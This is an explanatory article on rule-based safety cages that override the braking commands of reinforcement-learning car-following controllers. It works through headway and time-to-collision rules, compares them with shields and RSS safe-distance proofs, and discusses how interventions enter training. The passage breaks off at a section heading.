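# Rule-based safety cages as weak supervision for reinforcement learning in autonomous vehicle control

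## What is a safety cage, and why put one around a learning driver?

A safety cage is a small set of hand-written rules that checks a vehicle controller's commands during driving and replaces any that break a limit. Engineers first proposed cages for automotive software too complex to certify in the usual way. Later they put them around neural networks, whose inner workings are very hard to interpret. More recently, some researchers have kept the cage on while the network is still learning to drive. Each correction then prevents a possible crash and provides a little information about what the network should have done.

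The usual example is a car following another in a single highway lane. The controller operates only the accelerator and brake, which engineers call longitudinal control, and its task is to stay about two seconds behind the car in front. It isn't programmed with a way to do this, so at first it presses the pedals almost at random. It receives a score after every moment of driving, and with enough practice it should settle on the pedal positions that score well. Before that, it will probably hit the car ahead more than once. At 30 m/s, a two-second gap is 60 metres, and a car closing at 10 m/s would cross it in six seconds.

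### Learning to drive by trial and error

This kind of learning from scores is called reinforcement learning. At each time step, the controller receives a *state*, a description of the situation, and responds with an *action*. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) used a state of four numbers: the car's speed, its acceleration, its speed relative to the car ahead, and the time headway, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed. The action was a single number between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full accelerator). The simulation then advanced 40 milliseconds and returned the next state and a *reward*, which was highest when the headway was close to two seconds. The function that turns states into actions is the *policy*, usually written π, and in this paper it was a neural network.

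The learner does not try to maximise the reward of the next step alone. Its target is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r(s_i, a_i)$$

Kuutti and colleagues set the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.99. At 25 steps per second, a reward one second ahead keeps about 78% of its weight, and a reward ten seconds ahead keeps about 8%. In effect, the controller optimizes over a few seconds, roughly the time in which a rear-end collision develops.

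*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value, the expected return, among the subject's practical pitfalls. For example, when the gap to the car ahead is too long, accelerating brings the headway closer to its target and earns a good reward now, even if the car is then going too fast to stop four seconds later.

A policy can learn that braking earlier works better only if it sometimes brakes earlier. So the learner needs *exploration*, which means deliberately trying actions that do not currently look best. In the highway example, the algorithm adds random noise to the pedal command. The noise shrinks as training goes on, and successive values are similar, so the car speeds up or slows down for a while instead of jittering around one speed. At the start, Kuutti and colleagues write, the agent is "taking largely random actions", and it may need a great deal of training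 before it finds the ones it can learn its task from. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the danger remains after exploration ends. Penalties make unsafe actions rarer, but even when an agent always takes the action it currently rates best, that action is not guaranteed to be safe.

Many driving studies use an *actor-critic* algorithm, which splits the learner into two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. After each step the algorithm pulls the critic's estimate towards

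$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

that is, towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′. It then adjusts the actor so that its actions score higher with the critic. The reward therefore reaches the actor only through the critic. This matters later on, because a penalty for tripping the cage has to travel the same road.

The algorithm also keeps a *replay memory* of past steps, up to a million in Kuutti and colleagues' work, each stored as state, action, reward and next state. It trains on small random batches from this memory, so one near-miss can contribute to many updates. It can reuse old steps because it is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by an earlier version of the policy or another controller, or produced by noise. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from the current policy's own actions. When a cage overrides a command,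 the vehicle executes a different action from the one the policy proposed. An off-policy critic can learn from that step unchanged, provided the memory stores the executed action. But the step breaks the assumption behind an on-policy update, which is that the policy chose the executed action.

### Where the cage comes from

Safety cages predate their use with learning controllers. In *Safe automotive software*, Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) considered driver-assistance systems that could already influence how a car moved, at a time when the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 was about to impose new demands on their makers. They wrote that safety certification could be "very complex or even impossible" when such a system's function lay in complex software. They proposed a reference architecture with "adaptive software safety cages", which used fused data from several sensors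 and could be formally verified. The safety requirements on the vehicle's control systems could then be reduced. Nobody has to prove the complicated part correct if a simple part limits what it can do, provided the simple part is always running.

According to Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, Adler, Feth and Schneider made the idea more concrete in *Safety Engineering for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). Adler, Feth and Schneider based their cages on five constraints and tied these to the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, which ISO 26262 uses to set how rigorously engineers must guard against a hazard. One constraint concerned "accelerating if a slower vehicle is closely in front". It applies only to the combination, because accelerating is acceptable on its own and so, within limits, is being close behind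 a slower car.

In its simplest form, a safety cage can be a fixed limit on the controller's output, such as a maximum accelerator position. But a limit low enough to be safe in dense traffic would make the car useless on an empty road. Kuutti and colleagues therefore argued for context-aware cages, which adjust the limit to the current state. These cages allow full acceleration when nothing is ahead and forbid it when the vehicle in front is close.

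Their 2019 paper, a collaboration between the University of Surrey and Jaguar Land Rover, put two such cages around a neural network that had learned to follow a car by copying a simulated driver. After driving with the cages on, the network trained again in a separate round, using the cages' corrections as extra data. The 2021 study moved the cages inside reinforcement learning, where the network can learn from each intervention as soon as it happens.

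The term "cage" has since come to cover larger systems. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an architecture in which onboard monitors work with a remote centre, where human operators can supervise several vehicles and must confirm that a problem is over before the vehicle takes back responsibility. The cages in the reinforcement learning studies are much simpler, consisting of a few thresholds and a braking command.

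### Cages, shields and safety filters

One term related to the safety cage is the *shield*, which comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted it for reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing safety properties at run time. Their method starts with a coarse model of the vehicle's surroundings and a safety requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen over time. An algorithm treats the two as a game between the vehicle and its surroundings, and finds the states from which the vehicle can stay safe whatever the surroundings do. The shield then permits only actions that keep the vehicle in those states. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, at a point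 where nothing abnormal has happened yet, and the algorithm finds that point.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions in advance, or it can wait for the learner's choice and correct it if necessary. A safety cage for longitudinal control works in the second way, but it lacks a shield's proof of safety. Kuutti and colleagues took their risk thresholds from earlier work on headway and collision times, then tuned them to avoid collisions with as few unnecessary interventions as possible. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to the model, so the shield cannot prevent a hazard that the model leaves out.

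The other related term is *safety filter*, which *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) defines as a mechanism that changes a proposed action as little as possible to meet a condition derived from a model or a mathematical certificate. The same survey reserves *runtime assurance* for a monitor that switches to a trusted backup controller once the system leaves its operating limits. However, *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "safety filter" and "safety shield" interchangeably, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives both terms a single definition.

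A system's name is a poor guide to how it works. In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call their supervisor a "Parametric Safety Shield" but say they offer no formal safety guarantee. It consists of hand-written conditions with sixteen hand-chosen values, including a speed cap of 7.5 km/h and the edge of the parking lot as a coordinate on the simulator's map. It works mostly as a safety cage, although one rule presses the accelerator when the car has stalled, which helps the car finish parking but has little to do with safety. With the rules active, successful parking attempts in a single simulated lot rose from 327 to 375 out of 384.

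### What makes the guidance weak

In ordinary supervised learning, someone supplies the right answer for every example. *Weak supervision* uses guidance that is easier to provide but may be partial, imprecise or occasionally wrong. As an example of where a safety cage fits, a car is travelling on the highway at 30 m/s, 36 metres behind the next one, so its headway is 1.2 seconds.

A learner that imitates a human driver is given the correct action, say 55% braking. A learner that has only a reward tries a pedal position and gets a score for it, but isn't told which other positions would have scored better. The headway rule of Kuutti and colleagues provides something in between. At a headway of 1.2 seconds, it requires at least 40% braking. On a pedal scale from −1 to 1, this rules out everything above −0.4, or 70% of the range, and allows anything in the remaining 30%. The best action may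 well be to brake harder than the minimum. Kuutti and colleagues state that their cages "do not decide the correct action" and serve only as a fallback when the network underreacts.

The guidance is also rare. In ten hours of simulated driving, a deliberately undersized network triggered the 2019 cages for a total of 14.4 seconds. Such a cage gives no guidance on how to drive smoothly or whether to keep a headway of 2 seconds or 2.5.

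The cage can also be wrong. Suppose the car ahead has just changed lanes into that 36-metre gap and is pulling away. The gap is already growing without any braking, but the headway rule doesn't account for relative speed and still requires 40% braking. Sensor errors can also mislead the cage. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter using the same corrupted camera stream as the planner can repeat the planner's mistake. Similarly, a cage that uses the same faulty distance measurement as the policy can repeat the policy's mistake.

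The main reason to accept guidance of this quality is that the alternatives have drawbacks of their own. Full imitation needs recordings of an expert. Kuutti and colleagues report that NVIDIA's PilotNet learned to keep its lane from 72 hours of human driving. Even then, the learner tends to drift into situations that the recordings do not contain, where it has nothing to copy. The standard remedy is to have the expert label those situations afterward, which is expensive when the expert is a human driver. The 2019 study instead used the cages' minimum braking as the label, which is available only when the network's output is dangerous. Learning from reward alone needs no expert and works in every situation, but the learner has to discover by trial and error that tailgating is dangerous.

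Weak supervision can also come from people, and in driving this predates the use of rules. In *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning Without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018) relied on a human instructor who could not perform the task well herself but could judge from moment to moment how the learner was doing. They taught a network highway steering in the racing game Assetto Corsa, using only the picture on the screen. They first trained the network by imitation, then turned the instructor's judgements into a reward function, built a safety module, and finally applied reinforcement learning. They report that the method needed all of these parts. The instructor could judge any stretch of driving, good or bad, but her time was limited, whereas a safety cage takes very little computation to run but identifies only danger.

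### Protecting the vehicle and teaching the policy

A cage around a learning driver can do two separate jobs. It *protects* when it replaces a dangerous command before the vehicle carries it out. It *teaches* when the learning update uses information about the intervention, such as the corrected action or a penalty subtracted from the reward. The parking supervisor of Gao and colleagues only protects, because it leaves the underlying network unchanged. In a simulator, a cage can also teach without protecting, if the car is allowed to crash and every command the cage would have changed is penalised afterwards.

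In recent designs, a takeover has two separate functions, protecting the vehicle and teaching the learner. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) hand control to a human or rule-based expert when predicted danger passes a threshold. They call the intervention "not only protective but also instructional" because the system stores the expert's driving and trains on it. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) describes a similar design. When the robot leaves a predefined safety set, control goes to a verifiable controller, which then passes what happens during the takeover to the learner.

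During training, a safety cage can also help the learner indirectly. Kuutti and colleagues give two reasons: the cage removes unsafe actions, so the policy has fewer to try, and it keeps the car in safe states, so there are fewer situations to explore. A third reason is that a collision ends the episode in their set-up, so a car that crashes after eight seconds gathers very little experience of ordinary following. But Könighofer and colleagues note that overwriting actions may slow exploration and may obscure the link between an action and its reward, unless the reward is assigned to the action that was actually executed.

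A safety cage can be kept after training or phased out as the policy improves. Alshiekh and colleagues keep their shield in place throughout, so it corrects actions both during learning and in later use. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests shielding the policy early in training, with the designer gradually lifting the shield as the policy becomes safe on its own. If the cage stays, the policy and the rules should be judged together, and a mediocre policy may be tolerable so long as the rules correct its errors. If the cage is removed, safety depends on what the policy has learned. A good record with the cage on does not show that the policy is safe without it, because a policy that has always had a cage may never have needed to brake hard for itself.

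The 2021 highway study contains both ideas. Its abstract recommends the cage because it is fully interpretable and can therefore be verified and validated by traditional methods. In the driving tests, however, the study switches the cage off, so the policy has to keep the car safe using what it has learned. The interpretability argument applies only if the rules remain in the finished car, but in the tests a neural network alone controls the braking.

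## How do written rules become a braking command?

The safety cage of Kuutti and colleagues has only two rules. One works from the time headway (TH). The other works from the time to collision (TTC), the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed, which is how much faster the car is going than the one ahead. Each rule turns its measurement into a minimum brake value between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking):

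| TH | Minimum brake from TH | TTC | Minimum brake from TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.6 s | 0 | above 2.5 s | 0 |
| 1.6 s down to 1.0 s | 1.0 − 0.5·TH | 2.5 s down to 1.5 s | 1.25 − 0.5·TTC |
| 1.0 s down to 0.5 s | 1.5 − TH | 1.5 s down to 1.0 s | 2.0 − TTC |
| 0.5 s or less | 1 | 1.0 s or less | 1 |

The cage then compares the two minimums with the braking that the policy has proposed, and the car brakes by the largest of the three:

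$$b = \max(b_{TH},\; b_{TTC},\; b_{RL})$$

The policy can therefore brake harder than the rules require, but never more gently. When both minimums are 0, the policy has full control and can also accelerate. If either minimum is above 0, the car can't accelerate, because a single command controls both the accelerator and the brake.

A program that applies these rules must also handle a car ahead that is pulling away. The closing speed is then negative, and so is the TTC. Taken literally, a negative TTC falls in the bottom row of the table and triggers full braking, so a sensible program treats the TTC as infinite when the gap is growing.

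### Working through the rules at 30 m/s

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 30 m/s, 36 metres behind the next one, which gives a headway of 1.2 seconds. The headway rule therefore requires a brake value of at least 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4. If the car ahead is doing 25 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the TTC is 7.2 seconds, far too long for the TTC rule to require any braking. If the policy proposes a brake value of 0.1, the cage raises it to 0.4, but it leaves a proposal of 0.6 unchanged.

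Now suppose the gap is 27 metres and the car ahead is travelling at 9 m/s. The closing speed is 21 m/s and the TTC is about 1.29 seconds, so the TTC rule requires 2.0 − 1.29 = 0.71. The headway of 0.9 seconds requires 0.6. The larger value applies, so the minimum braking command is 0.71.

Kuutti and colleagues use both measures because each detects a danger that the other misses. If two cars are travelling 15 metres apart at 30 m/s, the gap between them isn't closing, so the TTC gives no warning, but the car behind would have very little time to react if the one in front braked. The headway is half a second, so the headway rule requires full braking. If a car travelling at 30 m/s is 54 metres from a stationary one, its headway and TTC are both 1.8 seconds. This is above the headway rule's threshold, but the TTC rule requires a brake value of 0.35.

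Except at its outer end, the TTC rule is the headway rule shifted by half a second, so a TTC of 1.5 seconds requires the same braking as a headway of 1.0 second. While the headway is 1.6 seconds or less, the TTC rule sets the minimum braking only when the TTC is less than half a second longer than the headway. The TTC rule becomes active before the headway rule only if the car ahead is travelling at less than 36% of the following car's speed. While Kuutti and colleagues were training their policy, the lead car never drove below 17 m/s, so the following car would have had to exceed 47 m/s, or 170 km/h. The TTC rule is mostly for queues and stationary obstacles.

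The minimum braking required by the headway rule jumps from 0 to 20% when the headway falls to 1.6 seconds, where the formula gives 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.2. At 30 m/s, this threshold is 48 metres. The rule lets a car just beyond that distance accelerate without restriction, but requires it to brake by at least 20% once it gets slightly closer. A policy that keeps the car at around 48 metres could therefore switch between accelerating and braking from one time step to the next.

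The step at 1.6 seconds probably serves to limit unnecessary interventions, which Kuutti and colleagues aimed to keep few. If the sloping line continued to longer headways, it would reach zero at 2.0 seconds, the headway the policy is supposed to keep, and the cage would brake lightly every time the car drifted slightly too close. A conference paper by Alms and colleagues, which puts the distance requirements of UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping into equations, also gives 1.6 seconds as the minimum headway above 60 km/h.

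### Do the rules guarantee anything?

Neither rule includes the road's friction, the car's mass or the strength of its brakes. This keeps the rules simple, but a brake value of 1 stops the car in very different distances on different roads.

The TTC rule applies full braking once the TTC has fallen to one second. At a closing speed of *c* metres per second, the gap is then *c* metres. The hardest deceleration that the tyres can produce is about μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is 9.81 m/s². If the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the car behind needs a distance of *c*²/(2μg) to slow down to that speed. It avoids an impact only if this distance fits into the gap:

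$$\frac{c^2}{2\mu g} \le c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c \le 2\mu g$$

The limit is about 19.6 m/s on a dry road with μ = 1 and 7.8 m/s on the most slippery surface Kuutti and colleagues simulated, where μ = 0.4.

These limits count only the full-braking zone, but the rules start braking earlier. If deceleration is proportional to the brake value and the policy adds no braking, the full TTC rule is enough for closing speeds up to about 29 m/s on the dry road and 11.6 m/s on the slippery one. The headway rule adds much more margin in moving traffic. At 30 m/s behind a car doing 25 m/s, it starts braking at a gap of 48 metres, and slowing by 5 m/s uses little more than 3 metres of that gap even at μ = 0.4.

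The headway rule adds nothing when the car ahead is stationary, because headway and time-to-collision (TTC) are then equal, and at equal values the TTC rule is always at least as strict. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 115 metres to stop, but the cage requires no braking until the gap is down to 75 metres. Even if the car braked fully from that moment, it would hit the stationary car at about 63 km/h.

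A threshold in seconds corresponds to a distance that grows in proportion to speed, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the closing speed doubles, a one-second threshold leaves twice the distance for braking, which needs four times as much. Every fixed threshold therefore has a closing speed above which it triggers braking too late, and that speed is lower on a slippery road.

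Kuutti and colleagues built their cage for highway following, and their simulated lead cars never stopped in the lane. A well-trained policy would also start braking long before 75 metres. But the cage exists for the cases in which the policy fails to do so, and in those cases the rules alone do not guarantee that the car stops in time. The calculation also used a constant speed for the car ahead, whereas a rule with a guarantee has to cover a car ahead that brakes hard.

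### A following distance with a proof

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which three researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from a bad but plausible sequence of events. The car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind takes some time to respond, and during that time it may even be accelerating. Then it brakes, but only moderately. The safe distance is the gap at which the two cars still don't touch:

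$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a*_acc during the response time and then brakes by at least *a*_min. The front car brakes by at most *a*_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. The small plus sign means that a negative result is set to zero.

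To put numbers on this, Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the rear car's braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's. With the rear car at 30 m/s and the front car at 25:

$$d_{\min} = 9 + 0.09 + \frac{30.6^2}{8} - \frac{25^2}{16} \approx 87 \text{ m}$$

The actual gap in the first example was 36 metres, far below the 87 metres at which RSS requires braking to begin. At 36 metres, RSS would require the car to brake by at least 4 m/s² once the response time is over. The cage required a brake value of 0.4, which on a dry road is also about 4 m/s² if deceleration is proportional to the brake value. The two rules therefore require similar braking at this gap, but the cage requires braking to begin later, at 48 metres.

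RSS also prescribes a *proper response* for when the gap falls below the safe distance. During the response time, the car may do anything except accelerate by more than *a*_acc. After that, it must brake by at least *a*_min until the distance is safe again. If it stops and the distance is still unsafe, it must not set off.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions has two steps, one of which concerns the formula. RSS assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is required to. So if the two cars ever have the same speed while both are braking, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end, and only those two moments need checking.

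The other step extends this to a whole journey. A car sets off at a safe distance. Before it can hit anything, the gap must shrink to the safe distance, which leaves just enough room for the proper response. The response ends with either the safe distance restored or the car stopped, and a stopped car may start again only when it is safe. The same argument then applies again, however long the journey lasts.

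The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than *a*_max. If it does, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say, there might be an accident. A cautious designer could set *a*_max very high, but then the last term of the formula would approach zero and the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. With the values above, that would mean a gap of 126 metres at 30 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the parameters, and they allow for different values on wet or icy roads.

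The choice of values greatly affects the safe distance. With both cars at 30 m/s, the example values give 70 metres, or 2.3 seconds. That is longer than the two-second headway at which the policy of Kuutti and colleagues gets its highest reward, so even following at that headway would count as dangerous under RSS. If the rear car's guaranteed braking is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls to 31 metres. On a road with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.4, the tyres cannot deliver even 4 m/s², so the proof would no longer hold for the example values.

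*Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to driver-assistance systems, contrasts RSS with "some heuristic of a braking profile". The sloping lines in the cage's two rules are a heuristic in this sense. The RSS guarantee is conditional too, because it depends on all road users complying with RSS. That condition gives the designer a list of assumptions to examine, which the cage's thresholds lack.

### States in which the car can always stay safe

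More generally, a proof of safety needs a set of situations in which the vehicle always has an available action that keeps it inside the set. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calls such a set *controlled invariant*. A vehicle that starts inside the set and always takes such an action never has an accident.

Derajić illustrates this with a robot moving straight toward a wall. At speed *v* and with a maximum deceleration of *u*, the robot needs a distance of *v*²/(2*u*) to stop. If it is any closer to the wall, it can no longer avoid hitting it. Robotics researchers call such states *inevitable collision states*. Removing them from the collision-free states leaves the largest controlled-invariant set. A check that tests only whether the robot is touching the wall would approve inevitable collision states.

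The same reasoning applies to the cage with a car ahead at constant speed in place of the wall. The safe set is then all gaps of at least *c*²/(2μg), where *c* is the closing speed. At the edge of this set, only full braking avoids a collision. At closing speeds below 2μg, the TTC at the edge is one second or less, so the cage applies full braking there. At higher closing speeds, the following car reaches the edge while the rules still require only partial braking. Above 5μg, which is 19.6 m/s at μ = 0.4, it reaches the edge before the TTC rule requires any braking.

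Real cars ahead do not keep a constant speed. Derajić's stricter definition for this case requires that the vehicle be able to stay in the set whatever the other party does within stated limits. RSS sets such a limit with *a*_max. The RSS set contains all gaps of at least the safe distance and the states a car passes through while it carries out the proper response.

Hasuo defines a safety rule as a condition that the car can check at the current moment, paired with a response. Whenever the condition holds, starting the response immediately must avoid a collision. For the cage, the condition would be a headway above 1.6 seconds and a TTC above 2.5 seconds, and the response would be the braking in the table. The stationary car on the slippery road is a counterexample, because at 76 metres both parts of the condition hold but a collision is already inevitable.

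Readable rules can still have a safety proof. *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020) describes a controller with a short list of speed levels, each with two distances calculated in advance. When the free road ahead shrinks to the minimum safe braking distance, the car drops to the next lower speed, and when it grows to the safe accelerating distance, the car moves up one level. These rules are about as simple as those of the cage, but their thresholds come from braking distances, and the paper proves that the controller is safe. The proof assumes that the vehicle can monitor the free distance continuously.

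A computer can also check the proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents RSS as a formal model in KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The paper proves that cars following the model in a single direction of travel do not collide. It then converts the model into Python in steps that preserve the proof, so the guarantee carries over to the code. With only a proof on paper, a programmer could still translate a correct formula incorrectly.

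For a controller that already exists, engineers can calculate the set of states from which it is safe. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) did this for a hand-designed car-following controller and compared the set with recordings of human drivers. Every recorded situation lay inside the set, so in theory the controller could have taken over safely at any point in those recordings. Engineers could use the same test to check whether a cage would have enough room to act in situations that occur in real traffic.

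When the controller is a neural network, its equations may be too complicated for such a calculation. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (2021) estimates the set from many sampled scenarios. It applies the method to a car that always brakes at 10 m/s² and to one that follows a standard car-following formula with braking limited to 4.67 m/s². Both cars needed a longer gap when they drove faster or the lead car drove slower. The result is statistical, with a stated confidence of 90% and a small tolerance for error, so it is weaker than the RSS proof, but the method can be used on policies for which nobody can write a proof by hand.

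### What lane changes add

A cage for longitudinal control can combine any number of rules by taking the largest braking value, because braking harder is always the safer response to a car ahead. RSS does something similar for traffic in a single lane: it calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby car and applies the strictest. This method doesn't extend to a car that can also move sideways, because no single direction is always safer. Kuutti and colleagues leave steering and objects in other lanes to future work.

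RSS deals with this by adding a safe sideways distance, which it calculates much as it does the distance to the car in front. The calculation allows for the possibility that both cars might drift toward each other during the response time and then stop drifting. Suppose the response time is 0.3 seconds, sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking is at least 0.8 m/s². A car moving toward its neighbour at 1 m/s then needs about one metre, plus a small margin because cars never hold a perfectly straight line.

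Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close lengthwise, but this is harmless while the sideways distance is safe. The correct response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a neighbouring car drifts over, both cars have to stop moving toward each other. If a car gets too close to the one ahead in its lane, it has to brake.

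Sometimes braking is not enough and the car should swerve. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* (RSS) page gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in front of the car. The car must then move into the next lane, even across a lane line, provided that this does not cause another collision. The system therefore has to check the move against every other road user nearby before swerving. At junctions, the limits for two other cars can contradict each other, and RSS needs right-of-way rules to decide between them.

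Rules for lane changes also need sensors that cover the sides of the car. In *Generating Edge Cases for Testing Autonomous Vehicles Using Real-World Data*, Karunakaran, Berrio Perez and Worrall (2023) recorded 81 real cut-ins and used them to search for dangerous variants in a simulator. In the riskiest one they found, the gap was below the RSS distance throughout, but the collision-avoidance system under test did not react because the other car was in its blind spot.

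## How do the cage's interventions teach the policy?

A safety cage can influence what a policy learns in three ways. It keeps the car out of dangerous states, so the policy gathers its experience in other states. It stops the car from carrying out dangerous actions. And if the designer adds a correction penalty, the policy loses some reward for proposing a dangerous action.

### One step of training with the cage on

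Kuutti and colleagues trained their policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy actor-critic algorithm. "Deterministic" means that the actor gives one definite pedal position for each state, so any randomness comes from the exploration noise. Suppose the car is again travelling at 30 m/s, 36 metres behind a car doing 25 m/s. One time step then goes like this:

1. The policy receives its four measurements, including a headway of 1.2 seconds.
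2. The actor proposes a pedal position and the algorithm adds noise. The result is, say, +0.3, or 30% accelerator.
3. The cage requires a brake value of at least 0.4 at this headway, so it changes the command to −0.4.
4. The car brakes at 40% for 40 milliseconds, and the simulator returns the next state.
5. The reward function scores the headway and takes off 0.1 because the command breached the cage.
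6. The algorithm stores the step in the replay memory.
7. It then draws 64 consecutive steps from the memory, about two and a half seconds of driving, and uses them to adjust the critic and the actor.

Even without a penalty, the cage causes the memory to fill with ordinary following instead of early crashes. The memory also contains no steps in which the car actually accelerated at a headway of 1.2 seconds.

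But by preventing crashes, the cage also removes a very strong training signal. If good following earns a reward of about 1 per step, then with a discount factor of 0.99, all future rewards together are worth about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A crash forfeits nearly all of that. A policy that never crashes needs another signal to learn that accelerating was a mistake.

The penalty can do this, but it is small. A five-minute episode at 25 steps per second has 7,500 steps, and the best episodes earned a total reward of about 7,500, or about 1 per step. The penalty of 0.1 per step is about a tenth of that. A one-second intervention reduces the undiscounted reward by 2.5 and the discounted reward by about 2.2. Even a policy that relied on the cage at every step would lose only about 10 of a possible 100 in discounted reward. The headway reward also falls when the car is too close, so the penalty is not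 the only incentive to keep back. Still, relying on the cage reduces the reward far less than crashing does.

Kuutti and colleagues also trained a version with the cage but no penalty, so readers can separate the effect of the penalty from that of safer experience.

### Four ways to record an intervention

A stored step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the cage intervenes, the stored action could be either the proposed +0.3 or the executed −0.4. Kuutti and colleagues use a single symbol for the action, so it is unclear which one they stored.

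The choice matters a good deal. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four possible records. In the example, with *r* for the headway reward, they look like this:

| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +0.3 | r |
| Proposed action with penalty | +0.3 | r − 0.1 |
| Executed action | −0.4 | r |
| Both | +0.3, and separately −0.4 | r − 0.1, and separately r |

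The next state is the same in every row, because the car only did one thing: it braked at 40%.

Storing the proposed action looks like an error, since the memory then contains a step in which 30% accelerator slowed the car down. It makes sense if the cage counts as part of the car's surroundings. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines such a "bubble-wrapped" environment formally. If φ(s, a) is the action that the filter lets through, the new environment has

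$$P_\phi(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a))$$

Here *P* gives the probability of each next state. In this environment, pressing the accelerator at a headway of 1.2 seconds slows the car down. A policy that learns this has learned something that holds only when the car has a cage.

An on-policy algorithm has to store the action the policy proposed. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used example, samples each action from the policy's probability distribution. It then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. This works because the actions were sampled from that distribution.

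Suppose the distribution is a bell curve centred on +0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The executed action of −0.4 is 3.5 standard deviations from the centre, so the policy would almost never have drawn it. In the basic form of the update, each action shifts the centre in proportion to its distance from it, so the executed action has 3.5 times the effect of a typical draw. If the step also turned out worse than expected, the update moves the centre away from −0.4, and the policy learns to accelerate harder in a situation where the cage braked because the car was too close.

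An off-policy critic can learn from either the action the policy proposed or the action the car executed. With the proposed action, it estimates what happens after the policy makes that proposal in a car with a cage, whereas with the executed action, it estimates what happens when the car carries out that action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) allows both for off-policy learning and describes the executed action as coming from an expert. The argument for using the executed action, as Krasowski and colleagues explain, is that the reward then corresponds to the step the system performed.

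Storing the executed action has a complication. The critic's target, *y* = *r* + γQ(s′, π(s′)), contains the policy's next proposal. If that is another +0.3, the critic has to estimate the value of accelerating in a state where the memory has no example of it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, point out that a critic trained on safe actions needs a safe action in its target too:

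$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \phi(s', \pi(s'))\big)$$

This corrects the critic but not the actor. If the actor's update still uses the critic's score for the proposed action, +0.3, it relies on a value that no data supports. The record of the executed action is a valid example of braking at 40%, but it contains no evidence that proposing to accelerate was wrong.

Recording both actions fills that gap. Alshiekh and colleagues suggested this for their shield, and Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) developed a recent version in *RECREG*. When their shield rejects an action, the algorithm moves that action's value towards zero, then updates the value of the executed action as usual. They argue that treating the proposed action as if it had been executed can leave the policy stuck on unsafe proposals, for example because an imperfect shield let some unsafe actions through early on and those actions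 earned high rewards.

For problems small enough to keep every value in a table, they prove that their method converges to the best policy among the permitted actions. The proof requires that rewards are never negative, so that zero is the worst possible value. The highway reward can be negative, because it penalises the car for moving away from its target headway. Zero could then be higher than the true value of a permitted action, so a designer would have to shift the rewards or choose a lower value for rejected proposals.

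### Comparing the records

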